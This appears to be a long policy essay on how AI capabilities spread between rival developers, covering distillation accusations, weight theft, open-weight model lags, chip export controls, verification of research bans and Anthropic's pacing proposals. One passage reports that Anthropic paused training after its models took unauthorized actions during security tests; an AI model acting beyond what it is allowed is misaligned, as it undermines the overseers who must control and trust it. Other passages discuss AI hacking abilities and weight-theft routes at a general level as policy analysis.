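Two companies found weaknesses in what they called "recent months", which suggests that such secrets may now last much less time than Cocks's did. Their statement does not establish this, because it leaves open whether they found the same weaknesses and how far apart in time. If the weaknesses were the same, one reason may be that leading models are trained on much the same published mathematics, which would make them more likely than two human teams to produce the same idea.

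The history of DES gives a stronger reason to expect shorter lags. That secret lasted because few outsiders had the necessary skill, which a sufficiently capable model gives to anyone who can run it. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suggests that this has already happened, and that the NSA had known of the weakness since it dropped 256-bit curves from its recommendations in 2015. If so, the secret survived eleven years of human research before AI found it. But Wang has only circumstantial evidence, and Whitehouse called the discovery new. The NSA was also worried about quantum computers in 2015, which gave it another reason to revise its advice.

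The findings need to stay secret only until people have replaced the weak encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing their systems in the first half of 2027, while Britain wants its highest-priority systems changed by the end of 2030. If the findings stayed secret for as long as Cocks's method did, until about the spring of 2030, most of the important changes could be finished or close to it. A delay of a few months would help only the fastest organisations. Even a long delay cannot protect messages that an adversary has recorded and will be able to read later.

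The NSA is trying to lengthen the delay. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI research on cryptography at the agency's request. The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for such work and a first look at any important finding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions.

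Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research themselves: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One source said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A long pause could therefore let a rival find the next weakness first. Some foreign cryptographers at American companies could also lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

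The NSA has a better chance of succeeding now than it had with voluntary review in 1981. Any mathematician could have rediscovered a secret then, whereas the agency can now slow the fastest known method by persuading three companies. This will work only while no one else can match those companies' models.

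## How AI capabilities spread between rival developers

How long a leading AI developer can stay ahead depends on what it can keep from its rivals. So far, rivals have usually matched a leading model within a year.

### What a developer can keep secret

A developer might try to protect its training methods, its model weights, its models' outputs, or the fact that a capability exists at all.

Training methods include the choice of data, the design of the model and the way the developer rewards good answers. Rivals can learn these methods from published research, from engineers who change jobs or from documents copied by spies, or they can work them out independently.

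Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and whoever has a copy can run it. A rival can't rediscover them independently, because its own training run would produce different numbers. The main danger is therefore theft, unless the developer publishes them. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, and closed if customers can only send it requests.

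A developer that sells access to a closed model cannot hide the model's outputs from its customers. A rival can collect those outputs and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. This resembles learning from a machine bought abroad, except that the developer keeps the model and can refuse to serve a customer.

A developer that wants to hide that a capability exists has to avoid showing it to outsiders, because rivals learn from any release or announcement that the capability is possible.

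### Methods that rivals worked out

AI companies used to publish most of their methods. In 2017, for example, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. In March 2023 OpenAI withheld the size, design and training method of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Other leading American companies have also become more secretive.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives two examples of methods that spread despite secrecy. In November 2020 DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the shapes of proteins far better than any other system, but at first it revealed little about how. Within seven months a small academic team came close to reproducing it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI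 kept the training method secret and hid the full reasoning from users. Within months several other developers had reasoning models, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025 and published its method.

In both cases a public demonstration had shown rivals that the problem could be solved. But Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas is enough to make up for a large gap in computing power. A developer that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, while the rival moved ahead. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), have used much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still had much to work out themselves.

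Ideas also spread when researchers change employers. Courts in California, where several leading developers are based, generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor. This movement of staff helps the leaders as well as their rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay.

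### Thefts and leaks

The best-known prosecution is of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. From May 2022 he copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he founded. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files explained how to train models but didn't include a model, and anyone using them would still have needed to build or buy the machines.

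Early in 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI staff discussed the company's technology, but did not reach the systems that held the models, according to the *New York Times*. OpenAI told its staff about the break-in but not the public, which learned of it when the newspaper reported it more than a year later.

Two known leaks of model weights came from people with permission to use them. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024 an employee of a customer leaked an older model belonging to the French company Mistral. Neither company had protected the weights as a state protects a bomb design, so the cases are weak evidence of how well strict security would work.

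The public record of such thefts is probably incomplete. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and a company that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

### The September 2026 advisory

American officials have complained most about distillation. They made their most detailed accusation in a joint advisory that the NSA, FBI and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) published on 8 September 2026. The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) since at least late 2024, in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the main models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The six companies allegedly got access through accounts and resellers that broke the American companies' terms of use, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

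The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. Their boldest claim is that it is the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, points out that this figure had convinced markets that a leading model could be built so cheaply.

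Most of the published numbers come from Anthropic. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June it told American senators that operators linked to Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington research group SCSP, divides the February total into at least 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts.

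DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a news agency's questions about the advisory, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, telling *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. But it conceded that the web pages used in training would have included some AI-written text.

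China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures against any sanctions (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). The ministry had replied similarly in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build its Kimi K3. CSET, an American research centre, notes in its introduction to that statement that the ministry denied Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). A Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited Chinese progress to self-reliance, but said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times' *US should refrain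 from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026)).

Some American companies are also wary of a crackdown. In July Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised access. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) also quotes a Chinese specialist who thinks the accusers lobbied rather than sued because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

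### How much distillation explains

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. This inference is weak because the number of requests does not show how much they improved a model. The figures for DeepSeek fit the claim particularly badly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long, it got a little over 1 billion tokens, whereas distilling R1 into another model can take about 4 billion. DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies' models, or from Claude without Anthropic noticing.

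The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. Most of them came out after R1 did in January 2025. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, which may explain some of the list, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. The mistake doesn't rule out the distillation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

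When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion weights, the smaller model scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9 per cent. From results like these, Epoch AI estimates that distillation could cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together, so by this estimate distillation would narrow such a gap but not close it. A developer also needs to do its own large-scale training by trial and error to get good reasoning. A distilled model may do well on the tests it was trained for but worse on other tasks.

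Opinions differ most about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. The American agencies say Moonshot trained it using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had made Fable 5 generally available only on 9 June, and eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates restrictions on it to 12 June. Moonshot would have had at most five weeks of access, which could have helped with the last stages of training but not with most of the work. *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, says distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree" and credits Moonshot's own work on data, algorithms and scale. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that other researchers pointed to K3's technical innovations and the lack of public evidence for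 the charge.

Only the developers know what went into their training data. As SCSP acknowledges, test scores cannot show how much of a company's progress was its own and how much came from distillation. The evidence best supports the view that distillation saved the Chinese companies a good deal of time and money, but worked only because they could already build strong models.

Distillation by itself mostly helps a developer catch up, but a company that catches up cheaply can spend the savings on its own research and may get ahead that way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a more reassuring view on the day of the advisory. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," he said, according to AP.

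### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so researchers often use them to measure how quickly capabilities spread. They usually calculate how much earlier a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many tests. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. But the margins of error overlap (148 to 159 for Kimi and 151 to 161 for Gemini), so the true lag could be quite different.

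Averaging over several models reduces this problem. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average gap since January at 8 points, or about four months of progress by closed models. Tech Jacks Solutions gives the 90 per cent confidence interval as 7 to 11 points, which would be about 3.5 to 5.5 months at the same pace.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of test questions, found a longer lag for open models on private questions than on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably more reliable.

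*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, compared the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models. The institute gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months before it. On the 32-step attack, it only matched a model nearly seven months older. The institute considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it had few of them. It also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its tests to them.

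The table adds three other measurements. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the institute's newer results.

| Source | Date | What the researchers measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
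| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General ability (GLM-5.2) | 3.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

These figures compare only released models. Closed developers often have stronger unreleased models, so the real lag is probably longer. A model can also match an older closed model and still trail the current leader. In June GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

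The gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed unevenly. SCSP estimates that on Epoch AI's index the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and 9 in November 2025. When Kimi K3 came out, it scored 158, against 163 for Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 158 twelve weeks earlier.

K3 surprised many people in the industry, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for another six months, according to Fortune (2026). In May Amodei had also said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted that statement with K3's strong results ten weeks later, though those results were on other tests. Axios' *White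 House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that a joint British and American evaluation found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than other leading models. In October Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months, which is at the low end of Amodei's range.

When an open-weight model catches up, anyone can get the capability, including people who could never have trained the model. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it or see what they do with it. The model may also be cheap to run. One attempt at a simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5. At list prices, an attempt would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a DeepSeek model, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

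### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to put on general sale. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic was trying to control who could use the model's outputs, but by announcing the capability it also told rivals that it could be built.

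Anthropic's lead lasted about three weeks at most, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. AISI lists GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's earlier model among those with the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. One company is unlikely to have copied the other in so short a time, so they probably reached this level independently, using similar methods and similar amounts of computing power. On 9 June Anthropic made a model of the same class, Fable 5, generally available, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

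The restriction looks more useful when Mythos Preview is compared with open-weight models. In mid-October the best of these at hacking was Z.AI's GLM-5.3, released in August. If Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months is counted back from that release, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of January or February, which predated Mythos Preview. Defenders therefore had at least six months before anyone could download a model that matched Mythos Preview. Anthropic's decision deserves only part of the credit, because Z.AI would have needed much of that time even if Mythos Preview had been on sale. But the restriction did prevent people without access from distilling the model, and Anthropic told the senators in June that distillation was helping China move towards the same abilities.

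How much the defenders gained depends on how quickly repairs reached users. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in the browser's open code, and each fix showed where a flaw was, much as the sentence cut from the Smyth Report pointed Soviet readers to reactor poisoning. A software company that publishes a repair weeks before delivering it to users may therefore help attackers, even those without a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

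### Would wartime security do better?

Ord predicted in 2022 that even if an AI developer's security were as tight as Los Alamos's, its key ideas would leak roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. He based this on how quickly Soviet spies had learned of British and American work on the atomic bomb. The British finished the MAUD report in July 1941 and Moscow had a summary of it that September, which fits the lower figure.

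Ord was arguing against a plan to build more powerful AI first and turn to safety only shortly before the systems reached general intelligence. If rivals are just behind, a developer following this plan will have almost no time to work on safety before they catch up. Ord concluded that research on safety and control has to proceed alongside work on making AI more powerful.

The known cases fall within his range. Other scientists took about seven months to replicate AlphaFold 2, and DeepSeek took four to replicate o1. But OpenAI had made the underlying discovery before it released o1. Journalists reported a breakthrough at OpenAI in November 2023 and later linked it to o1. Counting from that report, DeepSeek took about 14 months.

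This is a loose test, because the range is so wide and no AI company has had security like that of Los Alamos. The cases also seem to involve rediscovery more than espionage, and better security does not stop a rival from having the same idea. Nobody can count the methods that are still secret. Cryptographers kept some ideas secret for much longer than two years, but few outsiders were looking for them. AI research is more like nuclear physics in the 1940s, with many capable people working on problems they know to be important.

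Ord considers the objection that only the Soviet Union, with its large network and many local sympathisers, spied so successfully. He thinks a belief in open technology could motivate leakers as sympathy for the Soviet Union did. It might, but Ding had his own business to build, and commercial motives may prove more common.

Stronger security makes more sense for weights than for ideas, because an engineer can memorise a training method but not a large model. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, which take up roughly a terabyte. If a data centre limited outgoing traffic so strictly that a thief could take only 10 gigabytes a day unnoticed, copying the model would take 100 days, which would give guards time to detect the theft. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025. A company can also keep fewer copies and give fewer people access to them. But in *Securing AI Model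 Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, and thought that protection against the most capable states would take years and need help from national security agencies.

Weights are also worth more to a thief than methods are. A rival that learns a method still has to find the computing power, prepare the data and train a model, while one that steals the weights can start using the finished model within days. Weights are like enriched uranium in that they contain the result of the most expensive step. But an inspector can discover that uranium is missing by measuring what is left, and this check doesn't work for a copied file because the original is still there.

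A lead of a few months may become more valuable as AI does more of the research. Epoch AI expects that leading companies will be able to run more copies of the best models to speed up their own work, which could widen the gap even if rivals keep the same share of the world's computing power. A company could protect its lead by keeping its best model for internal use, so rivals could not distil it. But it would lose the income from selling the model, and outsiders could not test it or use it to repair their software.

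## Proposals to restrain AI by agreement and inspection

If a developer can keep its methods secret for only a few months, a government that wants to stop dangerous AI from spreading has to control something besides knowledge. Most proposals start with the chips that train and run the models. Some also limit research, and inspectors would have to check that developers comply.

### Treating chips like uranium

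The best-known plan, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), calls on governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded a company that prepares training data.

Both are physical objects that only a few organisations can make. Leading developers spend most of their money on computing, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. Chips are also harder to move abroad than a training method, which an engineer can email, because ten thousand of them need lorries, a building and a large power supply.

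The comparison between AI chips and uranium is imperfect. A bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, so inspectors can say how much missing uranium is too much. AI has no such threshold for the number of chips, because 1,000 chips running for 100 days can do roughly the work of 10,000 chips running for 10 days. But a smuggled chip loses much of its value within a few years as better ones come out, while stolen uranium stays useful.

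Under the plan, a seller would need a licence that named the chips and the buyer, and buyers would report every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres to compare the chips with the records. Between visits they would rely on tamper-evident cameras, as nuclear inspectors do. Owners would also have to show that they had scrapped their old chips.

Chips could help by reporting where they are. A computer at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem nearer without copying the secret key that identifies the chip. With several computers, officials could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres,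 which is usually enough to identify the country. A chip in the wrong country could then shut down. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to reduce smuggling rather than end it.

Under the plan, developers would also guard their model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, and governments would agree to ban publishing the weights of any model as skilled as an expert virologist. Companies that sell access to models would filter dangerous requests and check who their customers are.

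These measures would not keep AI from China. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it "implausible" that secrecy could be tight enough to stop a superpower. Achieving it would take years, and American AI companies would have to dismiss their researchers who are Chinese citizens, at least a tenth of the research staff at most of these companies.

For superpowers, *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on threats instead. It predicts that if a state seems close to dominating the others through AI, rivals will sabotage its project, starting with hacking and perhaps moving on to missiles. The hope is that this danger would persuade states to accept inspection. But when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's declared nuclear plants, inspectors lost track of the uranium. An attack on a data centre could likewise lead its owner to hide the next one.

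### American chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but its policy has changed often. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration announced that May that it would drop the rule. It has since formally repealed it, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia, the leading chip designer, sell China a more powerful chip than the rules had allowed.

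The controls had a large gap. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that Chinese companies unable to buy the best chips could still rent time on them in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop this by requiring licences to send advanced chips to five more countries, as Johnson (2026) describes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), quoting the *Wall Street Journal*, lists the countries as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. American companies operating there are exempt, according to Gayed.

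The rule took effect on 19 November. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the rule treats remote use of powerful chips as an export and gives companies until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access.

The same article cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. If each chip and its cooling need about 1.5 kilowatts, that is around a million chips. This is one firm's estimate of a trade whose participants try to leave no records. Members of Congress are asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into chips diverted through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

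A leak of that size would be a disaster if the material were enriched uranium, because one bomb needs so little of it. The total quantity matters more for chips, and China would probably have bought many more if the sales had been legal.

China also makes its own chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. A lack of the most advanced chip-making machines has held back Chinese factories. Only one company in the world, the Dutch firm ASML, makes these machines, and it may not sell them to China. Chinese output may have grown since Kessler gave his estimate.

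Export controls also give China a reason to build more chip factories. When the United States stopped taking orders for enriched uranium in the 1970s, it gave countries that depended on American supply a similar reason to build their own plants. If Chinese chips become good enough, American officials will lose their influence over Chinese buyers and much of their knowledge of how many chips China has.

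### Making AI research secret by law

Better methods let a developer do more with the same chips, so controls on chips alone would not stop progress. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines two ways that American law could go further. One is to require a company to get a licence before training or releasing a powerful model, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a medicine. The other is to classify certain AI research, even if a private company or a university did it. The precedent for this is the Atomic Energy Act, under which data about nuclear bombs is secret from the moment it is created.

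Classification would be harder to defend in court. American judges rarely let the government block publication in advance. Since 1971, when newspapers won the right to print a secret history of the Vietnam War, the government has had to show that publishing would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. The judge in the *Progressive* case thought an article about the hydrogen bomb met this standard, but the bomb's destructive power was already well known. Mark and Scher doubt that a forecast about future AI would persuade a court in the same way.

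Courts would probably protect training algorithms as speech, because engineers write and discuss them. The judges who ruled for Daniel Bernstein in the encryption case reasoned similarly about source code. Model weights are less likely to be protected, since nobody reads trillions of numbers to learn an idea. The government would therefore find it easier to restrict weights, which developers can already guard fairly well, than ideas, which spread more readily.

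Congress would have to pass a new law for either scheme, because no agency has the power to run one. Under ordinary rule-making, a major rule could then take seven months after officials have drafted it, because two White House reviews can take 90 days each and the public gets at least 30 days to comment. A rival could rediscover a method in that time. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of these steps.

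The government can move faster if companies cooperate. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly paused their AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, without any new law. But companies can refuse such a request, and it does not bind universities that never received one.

### What an inspector could count

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examines how governments could check on one another if they agreed to stop some kinds of AI research. The institute favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Scher leaves open which research to ban and lists 28 measures that might help to enforce a ban.

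Large training runs would be the easiest to check. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Such a cluster needs roughly 20 megawatts of power and a building that satellites can see. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could also compare factory records with the chips they found.

Research can take much less computing power than training a large model. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10²¹ operations, for around half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and a leading DeepSeek model. Eight H100s working at 40 per cent of their top speed could do that many operations in four days, but would need almost 400 years to train the largest Llama 3. Eight chips fit in one cabinet and use about as much electricity as four kettles, and Scher knows of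 no way to find every such cluster.

| | What inspectors could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory output and declared data centres | Small clusters and smuggled chips |
| Training | Code and data on monitored clusters | Runs in a secret data centre |
| Research | Plans, code and staff at known companies | Small experiments and unwritten ideas |
| Models | Tests of models that developers hand over | Copied weights and undisclosed models |

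Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would still need a large cluster to test or use its discoveries. Scher therefore proposes that anyone training a model on a large monitored cluster submit the code for review. If the code used an important method unknown before the agreement, somebody would probably have done forbidden research. An unauthorised uranium mine would have been a similar warning under the 1946 plan for atomic energy.

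This check would fail against a government with a large hidden data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. Informers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the best ways to find such a data centre. America's financial regulator pays informers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected from the Soviet biological weapons programme, revealed far more about it than outsiders had learned by watching it. Perhaps tens of thousands of people can now contribute to leading AI research, few enough for intelligence agencies to watch. But as AI takes over the research, a secret project will need fewer people, leaving fewer who could inform on it.

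Inspection also exposes secrets, which was one reason the Soviet Union rejected it in 1946. Scher suggests that an AI system could read a company's code and tell inspectors only whether the code broke the rules. The inspectors would need to be sure that the company had shown the system all its code and not tricked it. Nobody has yet built a version that rival governments would trust.

Even a strong right to inspect may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, but no member has ever done so. Scher also warns that governments could suppress political opponents with tools meant for watching researchers.

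Scher guesses that outlawing research and scaring off investors might cut the effort going into leading AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but acknowledges that this is speculative. The guess also measures effort rather than results, and a small group with very capable AI might achieve a lot.

### How much time a company can buy by itself

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development, and pointed to treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. In the Scientific American article *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the company really wanted to slow down.

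Anthropic paused some training later that summer, after its models took unauthorised actions during security tests. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

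On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law that would require outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have (Amodei, 2026). Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. He announced that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons, which were to allow time to protect Anthropic's weights better and to make the model more reliably do what its developers intend. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

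Outside forecasters expect it to make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to study the waiting periods, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

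| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
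| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |

The training delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. Gould and Bostock similarly say the waiting periods would have a modest effect because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is a little too low.

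These figures measure when dangerous capabilities arrive, which was only part of Anthropic's purpose. If the company also wanted to improve security before the new weights existed, its security staff gained the full six weeks to do so.

Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small, and that a complete pause is neither possible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so if Lifland is right, the United States could not slow down for that long on its own without falling behind. Lifland therefore wants American companies to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that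 they are serious, while the government tries to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed, the companies would resume research, but go as slowly as they could without losing to China.

### Talks with China and a bill to ban superintelligence

The two governments have agreed on much less than that. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel and wants further cooperation on safety, but without relaxing chip controls.

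Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, shortly after Washington had tightened those controls (Outlook India, *US-China AI Chip War*, 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said that AI should stay under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America (2026), no written statement from the talks included this. These accounts mention no limit on training and no right of inspection. A channel for discussing incidents could still keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, and neither country would have to reveal its research to use it.

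U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Reason magazine objected in November that the bill would make some existing AI illegal. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Neither ban has become law.

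An American ban on advanced AI would be relinquishment by one country, like Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. The United States lost little by that decision, but American companies and officials expect advanced AI to be extremely valuable. They would find it much harder to give up unless China made a matching promise that they could verify.

### Is the nuclear comparison any use?

Many critics think AI is too different from nuclear weapons for lessons from nuclear history to apply. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw such lessons and sets out the main objections. AI has uses across the whole economy. It consists largely of software, which is easy to copy and hard to detect. Private companies build it, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. It also changes quickly, and governments disagree about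 how dangerous it is, whereas the danger of the bomb was clear after Hiroshima.

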